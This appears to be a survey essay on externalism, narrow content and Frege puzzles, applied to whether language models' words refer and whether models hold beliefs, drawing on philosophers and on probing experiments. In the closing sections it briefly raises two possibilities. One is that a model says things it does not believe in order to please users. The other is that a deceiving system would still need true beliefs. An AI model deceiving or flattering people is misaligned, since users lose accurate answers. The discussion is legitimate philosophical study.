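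Burge accepts that causes of behaviour act locally, but denies that we must therefore classify them by their local features. For example, we call an organ a heart because of what it does in its normal surroundings. A similar organ whose function was to pump waste would be a different kind of organ, even if a surgeon could successfully swap the two. Burge also argues that actual psychological theories, such as David Marr's theory of vision, do not restrict themselves to narrow states, although Segal and the philosopher Frances Egan dispute his reading of Marr. If Burge is right, psychology can do without narrow content, but such content might still exist.

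Another argument concerns self-knowledge. Suppose Adam moves to Twin Earth without noticing. Over the years his "water" thoughts come to be about XYZ, but they seem the same to him. Loar thought we can tell by introspection whether two of our thoughts have the same content, but Adam can't tell by introspection that the wide content of his thoughts has changed. Burge replies that Adam can know what he is thinking at each time without being able to compare it with what he thought years ago.

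Burge allows something close to a second content. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that a person who incompletely understands an attitude has "some other content that more or less captures his understanding". The patient may well believe that he has some painful ailment in his thigh. But that content could also depend on his surroundings, since he learned "ailment" from other people, just as he learned "arthritis".

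The same point creates a difficulty for Chalmers. A scenario has to be described before a thinker can consider it, and the description cannot use words whose content varies with the surroundings. He therefore excludes most names, words for natural kinds and any word the speaker uses with deference. Even "clear liquid" is doubtful, because people on another planet might apply "liquid" to very fine sand. If Burge's argument works for nearly every kind of word, few words remain, and Sawyer argues that no suitable vocabulary exists. Chalmers replies that phrases like "the clear liquid in the lakes" are only rough guides to an intension, and that an idealised language could describe each scenario completely in neutral terms. Nobody has produced such a language, so his account depends on a claim that Burge has no reason to grant.

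### Whether an internal role is a content

A belief's content is supposed to settle what would make it true, and critics doubt that anything internal can do this. One theory identifies narrow content with conceptual role, which is the part a mental symbol plays in inference and decision. Suppose a thinker who believes P and believes Q tends to believe P\*Q, and one who believes P\*Q tends to believe P and Q. We would naturally say that "\*" means "and". But Adam's "water" has the same role as his counterpart's, and that role does not settle which liquid has to be in a lake for "the lake is full of water" to be true. The philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, left open whether conceptual role was a kind of content at all.

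Fodor once proposed that a narrow content is a rule that gives a wide content for each setting in which a person might have acquired the thought. Such a rule is neither true nor false. Loar said that psychological contents have "realization conditions", the possible situations in which the thought would be true if things were as the thinker conceives them. Stalnaker objected that we can identify these situations only by starting from wide contents, so narrow content would be derived from them.

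Chalmers has a good reply to both objections. An epistemic intension is a condition on the thinker's own world, and her belief is true if her world meets it. We can also work out the intension without first knowing the wide content or asking what the thought would have meant in another scenario. For example, the thought that someone is thinking is false in a scenario that contains no thoughts.

Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue in *Narrow Content* (2018) that even this condition is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of Mirror Man, whose brain is perfectly symmetrical. Each half contains a thought that he would express as "Kit is human". The thought about a person on his left is true, and the thought about a wax figure on his right is false. The two thoughts are internally alike and belong to one person at one time, so they should have the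 same narrow content and the same truth-value.

Some defenders reply that the two halves of the brain are two thinkers, but Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that this reply does not cover. Chalmers has suggested a more promising reply, that a thought's content depends on which particular thought it is as well as on what it is like. Exact duplicates could then differ in content. This is a significant concession, but it does little to weaken the treatment of Frege cases, where the thinker's two ways of thinking already differ internally.

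### Where the view parts from Frege and Russell

A Fregean holds that Lois's two beliefs differ in content, while a two-content theorist holds that they differ in narrow content but have the same wide content. On the second view, the difference test detects only differences in narrow content. The Fregean premise that nobody rational believes and doubts the same content at the same time is then true of narrow content but false of wide content.

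Narrow contents, as Chalmers defines them, are also coarser than Fregean thoughts. Like Stalnaker's sets of possible worlds, they do not distinguish one mathematical truth from another. Chalmers admits that this leaves out differences that matter to how people think, and suggests using a finer set of possibilities. Narrow contents are also easier to share than Fregean thoughts. As the 1995 version notes, Frege tied the sense of "here" to a particular place, whereas an epistemic intension for "here" picks out wherever the thinker is.

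Russellians can agree with everything the two-content theorist says about wide content. The two sides disagree about whether the way Lois takes that content, which Salmon calls a guise, is itself a content. The two-content theorist says it is, because it can be true or false and can imply or contradict other contents of the same kind. They also disagree about belief reports, since Salmon thinks "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" is true and Chalmers thinks it is false. Chalmers adds that if Salmon is right, his own account still describes when such reports seem correct.

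Unlike both sides, Burge holds that a single content can be fine-grained enough to distinguish "water" from "H2O" and still depend on the thinker's surroundings.

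## Whether a language model's words get their reference from human speakers

Burge's patient has beliefs about arthritis partly because he learned the word from people who already used it for a disease of the joints. A language model also learns its words from people, through its training text. If the model's word "Peano" stands for the mathematician because earlier writers used the name for him, the model has inherited the word's reference.

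This question is about what words refer to, which can differ from what a speaker has in mind. In Green's example in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, a neighbour admires a wolfhound and says "That deerhound is beautiful". She is talking about the wolfhound, but the word "deerhound" still refers to another breed. A model's words might likewise refer to things even if the model has nothing in mind.

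### The argument from a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from Putnam. At a picnic, ants leave a pattern in the sand that looks like the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, happens to text you the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something about Peano, which is false because Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

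A model may seem more like the ants than like Luke. A model trained only on text has never seen or touched anything, and the arrangement of symbols does not determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen ask in reply what makes Luke different from the ants. Suppose he has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one he repeats. He could not tell Peano from Gödel, and the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

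1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has no experience of him and is wrong about him.
2. So a word can refer to something without its user having experience of the thing, true beliefs about it or the ability to recognise it.
3. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.
4. The text that developers use for training consists of words with histories of this kind.
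5. So a model's words can refer too, provided that training connects them to those histories in the right way.

Mandelkern and Linzen treat models' fairly ordinary conversation as initial evidence that models belong to our speech community, but they do not claim to have proved that training makes the right connection. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a screen for exchanging messages. If Izzy learned to converse through the screen, most of us would accept that he could write about Peano. The example is a good reply to the view that text can never be enough for reference. It is less helpful against the view that reference requires intentions, since Izzy is a person and presumably has them.

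### What history leaves open

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's history can't settle its reference, even for human speakers. The argument assumes that explaining why something is so means explaining why it is so rather than something else. For example, paresis is a disease that develops in about one in ten people with untreated syphilis. If John had untreated syphilis and his friends did not, that explains why he got paresis and they did not, but it doesn't explain why he got it and another untreated patient did not.

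The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth have never come across XYZ. But it does not explain why the word refers to H2O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water contains oxygen and so the word's history involves both.

Ostertag considers whether chemists could settle what "water" refers to, since they might reserve the word for pure H2O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, and their standards vary even in the laboratory. A chemist who wants a warm water bath will accept the normal mixture of isotopes, but may need something more exact for a study that isotopes could affect. For this to work, other speakers would have to defer only to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do so without beliefs or an ability to tell those uses from the others.

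This objection is strong against the view that reference consists only of history, but weaker against the view that speakers inherit reference from earlier speakers. People have somehow settled that "water" stands for the compound, and later speakers can use the word without settling this again. Luke, for example, need not have considered whether "Peano" names a man or only his head, even though everyone who met Peano also encountered his head.

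The remaining problem is how a later speaker takes over a word. Ostertag points out that Kripke required the later speaker to intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Ostertag agrees that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if reference did not require deference to other speakers, but doubts that either condition holds.

### Whether a model needs an intention

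Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish two intentions that reference might require. The first is to refer to whatever fits the speaker's main beliefs, but Luke's case shows that reference does not require this. The second is an implicit intention to follow the community's use. We readily attribute this intention to children who could not explain what a community is, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

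In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that a model's words can refer without the intention Kripke requires, which is to use a name for the same thing as the person one learned it from. Koch assumes that models have no mental states. People usually use a familiar name automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker does not intend to depart from the earlier use. When someone first learns a name, though, something must ensure that their future use will continue other people's use. Koch argues that a model's design does this in place of a human intention, because developers build models to apply words as the training text applies them. Kripke wanted to exclude cases where someone takes a name and gives it to something else, such as a pet aardvark, and Koch thinks that training excludes these too.

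*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch in the journal nonsite, disputes this account of training, arguing that training uses people's posts only as data about which words are likely to follow which. Someone who counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books does not take on Kant's thoughts. But such a count ignores nearly everything about a book, while a model that predicts well what people write after "Peano" has to pick up a good deal that depends on who Peano was. The paper accepts that a model's probabilities implicitly contain a semantics and a picture of the world. It also cites ChatGPT's account of its training, which is weak evidence because ChatGPT can only repeat what people have published about such systems.

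The paper proposes that a model's words have meaning because of what its designers intended. It describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. A bank's automatic messages to "Samuel" refer to one or the other, although no employee is thinking of either man, because the bank and its customers set up the system for that purpose. Designers likewise built ChatGPT to give true answers. The analogy is incomplete because each customer filled in a form that connected "Samuel" with him, but a general aim of giving true answers does not connect "Peano" with Peano. To make that connection, the designers have to rely on what the name already means in the training text. The paper agrees that the text matters, since it holds that an accidental duplicate of a model, with no training on human writing, would not produce truths.

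Green has a different objection to Koch. Models do not use words in just the same way as people, who can describe a red ball in front of them or apologise for something they did. Koch can reply that these differences do not matter as long as the reference stays the same.

Green also offers a simpler argument, based on the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is the act of uttering words as words of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. It would still mean that the dog barks, so he could say something true without knowing what he was saying. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. This argument also covers words such as "not" and "all", which did not enter the language by someone naming a thing.

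### Words with more than one meaning

The case for requiring intentions is strongest when a word has several meanings. In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see it is sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners would naturally take it to mean the sports equipment.

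Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing plays this role in a model. On their view, when ChatGPT writes that a bat is a mammal, readers supply the meaning themselves, as they might with a trail left by an ant. They argue partly that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning the word has. That is true only before the first layer, because each layer then adjusts the numbers to fit the surrounding text. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an early language model, which found that the numbers for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different meanings. If a model wrote "Kim won't eat the kiwi", its internal activity could therefore indicate whether "kiwi" meant the fruit or the bird.

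Here a cluster of numbers only has to select between two meanings that English speakers have already given the word. It seems able to do that, since the numbers also affect what the model writes next, even though the cluster may not be an intention and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add that we could interpret the numbers in many ways.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, training on them would produce the same model. They conclude that models respond to patterns that correlate with meaning, not to meaning itself. This does not count against the view that a model's words inherit their reference from human speakers. The patient in Burge's imagined community is also exactly like the patient in ours, yet his word "arthritis" applies to different ailments.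 If reference depends on a word's history, two identical models could likewise use one word for different things.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument covers few words. It suits names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", but the history of "democracy" or "mathematics" does not lead back to an object. It also doesn't clearly cover "here", which normally refers to the speaker's location, because it is unclear where a model is.

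Baggio and Murphy also reject the underlying picture of language. They think that a word is a set of instructions to systems in the mind, and that people understand one another because their individual languages overlap, not because their words share a connection with things. They ask us to consider a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. They think that even fluent writing about historical figures from this model would obviously have no philosophical importance. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept this. On their view, such a model would differ from one trained on Wikipedia because the trails have no history that connects them with Peano.

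Baggio and Murphy nevertheless want to be able to call a model's biography of Peano true or false. They suggest that the text can be about Peano, without its words referring to him, if it would be about him had a person written it. This is nearly as good as reference for checking a biography, and it still relies on human speakers to settle whom the biography is about.

### Theories without intentions

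In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) looks for theories of language that would count a model's words as meaningful even if the model has no meaningful mental states. The first comes from Gareth Evans, who held that each name has a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add information to the practice. Consumers store and use what producers have passed on. For example, everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle".

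According to Grindrod, models are consumers of every name they use. They can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase the answers, which suggests that they have stored the associated information. Some of this information may be false, as with Luke, but the name still refers to whatever its producers were dealing with. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this condition and suggests that later parts of a conversation can help settle which practice a word belongs to.

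Grindrod's second theory comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who holds that words survive because their use benefits speakers and hearers. On her view, this history gives each use of a word its meaning, whatever the speaker has in mind. For a model's use of a word to belong to that history, the purpose the word has served must help explain why the model produced it. Grindrod thinks it does, because training captures the factors that led people to use the word where they did. A program that used only the preceding word would capture very little about these factors.

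Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had proposed a more general change in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They argued that before we apply existing theories of reference to AI, we should remove the conditions that suit only human beings. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain, one result is that a name used by a system can stand for the dominant causal source of the training information associated with that name. If most of the information associated with "Peano" came from Peano, the name stands for him, even if the system has no beliefs or intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen doubt that the theories need changing, because they think the standard versions may already apply to models.

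Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to Cappelen and Dever's idea on the grounds that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of the information linked to the name in the training text came from a famous boxer, "Muhammad" would refer to the boxer even when a model was telling some other Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection to a rule that gives each name a single source. The idea would be more plausible if reference depended only on the information that the model was using at the time.

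### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are technologies for passing on what people have written, like libraries or photocopiers. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the copier has no intentions, because the words on the copy derive their reference from the original. The copy would refer to him even if the original page had fallen into the machine by accident.

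Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that these can still derive their meaning from the training text. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names from its data. If it turns "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program copies a name and preserves the structure of a meaningful sentence. A program that chose every word at random would also copy words that refer, but Lederman and Mahowald would not count its output as meaningful, even if it happened to form a sentence.

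Bibliotechnism has more trouble with new names. Suppose a user asks a model to invent a board game, and the model calls it "Torvane" and then discusses the rules of Torvane. Nobody has used the name for this game before, so the model can't have copied its reference. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They argue that bibliotechnism can account for such cases only by becoming so complicated that it loses much of its appeal.

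A simpler explanation would be that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, and intended to name the game. According to interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if supposing that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that novel reference is evidence of attitudes for anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true.

A bibliotechnist could reply that "Torvane" stands for whatever fits the description "the game set out above", whose words have their usual human history. Koch allows that models could in principle introduce names by description. But the bibliotechnist still has to explain what connects the name with this description and not another. People make the connection by deciding to. Perhaps the model only reproduces a pattern common in its training text, where writers often invent a thing, name it and keep using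 the name. This explanation is possible, but it is less direct than saying that the model meant to name the game. If the user then starts to call the game Torvane, the user's intention may also be enough to give the name its reference, so the clearest cases are those in which the model uses the name first.

### Two names for one planet

Suppose that models inherit reference from human speakers. Earlier speakers used both "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" for Venus, so both names refer to Venus when a model produces them. If a name's content depends only on the object its history traces back to, then the two names have the same content. Russellians will accept this, but Fregeans will say that it leaves something out. The inheritance argument doesn't help us choose between them, since both sides already agree about what the names refer to.

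A Fregean cannot separate the contents by the names' histories, even though one name began with sightings in the evening and the other with sightings in the morning, because histories and contents do not match one to one. Peter takes opposite attitudes to "Paderewski had musical talent", although the name he uses has one bearer and one origin. Conversely, "Tchaikovsky" and "Chaikovsky" came into English through different transliterations, yet someone who knows this may treat them as a single name.

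The number of words is no better a guide. Green points out that "Aristotle" in a model's training text sometimes means the philosopher and sometimes the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, so one word can inherit two referents. "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" inherit the same referent, the footballer. A model that answers a question differently depending on which of his names is used may still be talking about one person, just as the patient and his doctor can disagree about one disease. But the shared reference doesn't show that the model has only one content.

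### What else a community could pass on

A community might pass on information as well as reference. On Evans's account, the practice for "Hesperus" could include facts about the evening sky, and the practice for "Phosphorus" facts about the morning. A model that had stored both would have inherited different information with each name. However, Evans did not think that this information determined what a name stood for, and the Russellian can say that it only affects how someone takes a content. The model's training text may also include the fact that the names co-refer, since much modern writing that mentions Hesperus and Phosphorus together is about Frege's puzzle.

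*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* holds that a model treats names more or less as descriptions. This makes the difference between names greater, because two names with different descriptions would differ in meaning. But it also raises the same problem as Luke's case. If a model's only information about Peano were that he proved arithmetic incomplete, its word "Peano" would refer to Gödel.

The patient in Burge's example gets both a word and a concept from his community, and he uses the concept to think about his ankles and wrists. Burge also allows that "water" and "H2O" can express different concepts of the same stuff. If a model could acquire concepts in this way, it might have two for Venus. But the argument about Luke and the ants is meant to show only that a model's words can refer, and Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Someone who repeats "Mbwa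 anabweka" has used a word for dogs without having a thought about dogs. To conclude that a model has concepts, we would need a reason to think that its words express beliefs it has.

Members of a community also correct one another, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, whose argument Grindrod discusses, think that correction in later training can connect a model with the world. When people rate answers for truth, they give the model a standard beyond predicting the next word. Grindrod finds it odd that such a minor stage could determine whether a model's words have meaning, since models write impressively before they reach it. This objection was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because later training has since accounted for a growing share of models' improvement. But models can still produce apparently meaningful text without that training.

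However, correcting the model's answers for truth would not give "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" different contents. Whatever is true of Pelé is true of Edson Arantes do Nascimento, so a rater who checks only the facts will apply the same standard to both names. If anything, this should remove differences between the answers the model gives using each name. A community could give the names different contents only through other norms, such as what counts as evidence for a claim. For example, someone who does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus has reason to look at the evening sky to check a claim about Hesperus, but not to check a claim about Phosphorus.

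A user's correction of a model also has a less lasting effect than the doctor's correction of the patient. The patient can remember what he learned, but a model's weights normally stay fixed, so the correction may last only one conversation. Koch notes a similar limit on names that a model picks up from a user.

### Which community a model belongs to

Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities, because its training text comes from so many. This hardly matters for "Peano", which they all use for the same man, but it matters more for a word like "boot". Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and they think a speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. With a model, the user's spelling and the subject of the conversation will often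 favour one reading. Green allows that sometimes nothing will determine which reading is correct, and thinks the same is true of people.

Words like "arthritis" are more difficult. In each version of Burge's thought experiment, the patient lives in one community, and its use of the word helps to fix what he believes. A model's training text could include both uses, with medical articles that apply the word only to joints and casual writing that applies it to any lasting ache. Something then has to select one use. If the model's internal activity does this, as it may with "kiwi", facts about the model matter more than facts about the patient did in Burge's argument. The community would supply the possible meanings but not determine which one the model was using.

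Baggio and Murphy also ask whether the member of the community would be the model or a character it plays. They think the character is the better candidate, because users talk to the character, but they doubt that either can refer to things. One model can play a Canadian shoemaker in one conversation and a British mechanic in the next, and "boot" would mean something different in each. If each character counts as a separate speaker, conflicting answers from the shoemaker and the mechanic would be like a disagreement between two people. The difference test would not apply to them, because it requires one thinker to take both attitudes.

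## What it takes for a language model to have beliefs

The difference test depends on whether one thinker takes different attitudes to two sentences, so it can apply to a language model only if the model has attitudes. Some researchers search a model's internal activity for a state that plays the role of belief. Others ask whether attributing beliefs to the model helps to predict what it does.

### Four criteria for an internal belief

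Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens. But a model can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain, so they can look for an internal marker that separates the sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for counting such a marker as a belief, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

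Accuracy requires the marker to agree with the facts on most questions that the model should be able to answer. If a model performs well because of what it believes, many of its beliefs should be true. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that met this requirement on their own test sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein then added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had apparently learned to detect some property that correlated with truth only in sentences without "not".

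Coherence requires the beliefs to be roughly consistent, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. A marker passes if it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. Collin Burns and colleagues designed a method that searches for coherent markers, but its results changed when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences using negation. Coherence alone is not enough to identify beliefs, because a marker for what most Westerners believe could also be coherent.

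Applying this criterion to co-referring names requires taking a side in the dispute about content. On the Russellian view, "Pelé was born in Brazil" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento was born in Brazil" have the same content, so a model that marks one true and the other false is incoherent. On the Fregean view, the contents can differ, and the model may just lack information, as Lois Lane does.

Uniformity requires that one method of reading the marker work for every subject. We can picture a model's activity on each sentence as a point in space, with true sentences lying in one direction and false ones in the other. A model passes if the same direction separates true from false sentences about both cities and plants. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction seemed to differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak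 evidence against uniformity. They admit including the criterion partly for convenience, since researchers could hardly find beliefs that a model stored differently for every topic. A model that failed it might still keep track of the truth in different ways for different topics.

Use requires the model to rely on the marker when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple for a rainy day. Researchers then change its activity so that the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" switches from true to false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it passes the test. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model carries but does not use. Marks and Tegmark tried a simpler version, switching the marker while a model judged whether a statement was true. Use is harder to test in general because a belief can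 affect almost anything a model writes, depending on the model's other beliefs and aims.

### Beliefs as an explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour as that of a rational agent. They do not require any particular internal state. Lederman and Mahowald applied this view to newly invented names. On this view, beliefs and desires must be attributed together, because taking an umbrella is a sign of believing that it will rain only in someone who wants to stay dry.

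This standard may be too easy to meet, since we could describe a thermometer as believing that the room is warm. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses the philosopher William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which fitting such a description is enough for belief, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. It concludes that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, still have beliefs and desires on every viable interpretationist theory.

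Smolin and Wilder turned the idea into an experiment. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked 16 questions about each one, such as how likely the patient was to have kidney disease, whether to test for it, and whether to accept a bet on it at given odds. They did the same with players in the game Werewolf, one of whom is secretly the werewolf, and with the results of social science experiments. If a model has a degree of belief about a patient, a single number should account for all its answers about that patient. The researchers inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

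For highly capable models, the predictions scored about 0.8 to 0.95 at ranking cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable. Using two numbers for each patient did not noticeably improve the predictions.

The best models' answers are therefore orderly enough for an interpretationist to credit the models with beliefs about these matters. But all 16 questions came with the same description of the patient. The experiment shows that a model has a fairly stable degree of belief in a claim worded one way, but it did not test whether that degree of belief would be the same if the patient were referred to by another name.

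A model's own account of its reasons is a less reliable guide than its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had eight versions of fairly small models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A simple statistical formula fitted to earlier choices predicted 80.4% of new ones. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most, but their answers matched the formula's only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the formula, which is only a reconstruction. Freedman and Toni use the term "superficial belief" to mean that the choices follow a pattern that the model can only partly report.

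### Logging a model's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers proposes using both behaviour and internal mechanisms to work out a system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs and desires. Researchers need to know which proposition a model represents, not just which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" could be active whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that wants an earthquake.

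Many people deny that AI systems have minds, and beliefs are usually thought to require one. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using generalised propositional attitudes. A thermostat has such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if it has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. A mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings also counts, although it isn't structured like a sentence. The puzzle about names remains because these attitudes still have contents. We can ask whether a model represents the same thing under "Pelé" as under his full name without deciding whether the model has a mind.

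His long-term goal is thought logging, in which a second system would take in the facts about a model's computation and produce a running list of the model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be infinite, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so the log would have to include only active judgements or the most important attitudes.

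Chalmers expects this to take decades, and current methods are limited. The technique that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome seems to respond to words more than to concepts, because it handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. Most probes can detect only the one proposition that researchers trained them to find. Jiahai Feng and colleagues did better with probes that separately identify the people and countries in a text and then detect which person goes with which country. They could recover that Greg lives in Italy without training a probe for that claim. But a probe that identifies people by their names would presumably list Pelé and Edson Arantes do Nascimento as two people unless something else connected them.

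Burge's anti-individualism is a further difficulty. If content depends partly on a thinker's surroundings, nobody can read it off the computation alone. Chalmers suggests three ways to handle this:

- Give the logging system facts about the model's environment as well. It is hard to specify in advance which facts matter, and some may be unknown.
- Log only narrow content.
- Use environmental facts where they are available, and elsewhere replace words such as "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

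He thinks the descriptions would usually explain behaviour nearly as well. However, descriptions containing "here" suit a model badly, since it has no clear location.

These options can also give different results for co-referring names. A logging system with information about the relevant history could record that "Pelé" and the full name stand for one man, and enter the same wide content for both. A system that used descriptions might log one belief about "the footballer people call Pelé" and another about "the man with this legal name", which have different contents. The log would then reflect a decision about how to describe contents, so we could not use it to settle whether the model has one content or two.

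### Whether there is one correct interpretation

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that there may be no unique set of attitudes for a thought log to record. It draws on Quine and on Donald Davidson, who held that we interpret people by finding the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of what they do. Several incompatible sets may do this equally well. For example, a model that recommends testing a patient might believe that the disease is likely, or that it is unlikely but missing a case would be terrible. If nothing about the system settles which interpretation is correct, the contents of a thought log depend on the interpreter's choices. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

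More evidence can narrow the possible interpretations in the medical example. Smolin and Wilder varied how serious each kind of mistake was in their instructions, which helps to separate the probability a model assigns to the disease from the weight it gives to missing a case. Chalmers can also appeal to internal mechanisms. He grants that theories based only on how a system uses a state often leave the state's content indeterminate, and notes that philosophers increasingly also consider what information the state carries.

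Information does not help with co-referring names, though, because a state that carries information about Pelé also carries information about Edson Arantes do Nascimento. If a model affirms something under one name and denies it under the other, a Fregean can attribute two contents to it, and a Russellian can attribute one content that it takes in two ways. Both interpretations may fit everything the model says. The abstract does not discuss names, but its objection is especially hard to answer in this case.

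### Reasons to doubt that models believe anything

Some sceptics point out that developers train models to predict text, not to say what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who wrote that a bare language model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because it only predicts sequences. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues call models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they reproduce statistical patterns without understanding them.

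Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and as a by-product we came to have many true beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, similarly argue that a model would predict a physics textbook better if it represented some physics. Their main example is the Othello network, which learned from lists of moves alone. Probes read the board from the network's activity with an error rate of only 1.7%. In another test, researchers left out of the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. The network played those games just as well, so it could not have memorised them. But Goldstein and Levinstein also mention later work suggesting that the network picks its moves using thousands of narrow rules, so it may represent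 the board without reasoning about it as a person would.

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) object that prediction explains too little. We can say after the fact that a model was predicting the next token, whatever it wrote, but this doesn't tell us beforehand what it will write. Prediction also doesn't exclude other abilities, since continuing "2 + 2 =" correctly is a way of doing arithmetic. We can explain a person's action by what happened in the brain without denying that the person acted on a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the sceptical argument works better against a model's reports of conscious experience, because the training text contains so many such reports by humans.

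A more serious problem is that models' answers are unstable. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, and a model may agree with contradictory claims in different conversations. Goldstein and Levinstein think this may be the greatest threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model has a stable aim, such as pleasing the user, and so says things it does not believe.

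Instability can also have causes that do not count against belief. Grzankowski and colleagues mention models that miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive tokens rather than letters, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. Chalmers allows that when a model's answer depends on the prompt, the model may have no stable belief on the matter and may just make different judgements at different times.

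These replies show that belief is compatible with some inconsistency. But we could explain away any inconsistency by saying that the model was lying or that a different agent was speaking, so both explanations need independent support. The kidney disease experiment is better evidence, because it measured consistency directly and found much more of it in the most capable models. If each conversation had its own believer, researchers testing co-referring names would have to ask about both names in the same conversation to find a split in one believer's attitudes.

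Sceptics can also point to role-play. A model can write as a flat-earther, and what the character says does not show what the model believes. The helpful assistant that users normally talk to may be a character as well. This possibility weakens the evidence from a model's words more than the evidence from its internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a system that wanted to deceive people would need true beliefs as much as an honest one would. A model playing a character might likewise draw on beliefs that the character does not express.

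In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein wrote that language models did not engage in long-term planning. Coding agents now divide a large task into steps, test their work and revise the plan when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein think an interpretationist would naturally describe these agents as having beliefs about the code and intentions to change it. However, the user supplies the goal, and the agents they describe begin each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but that it remains open whether models have beliefs and desires in the full sense.

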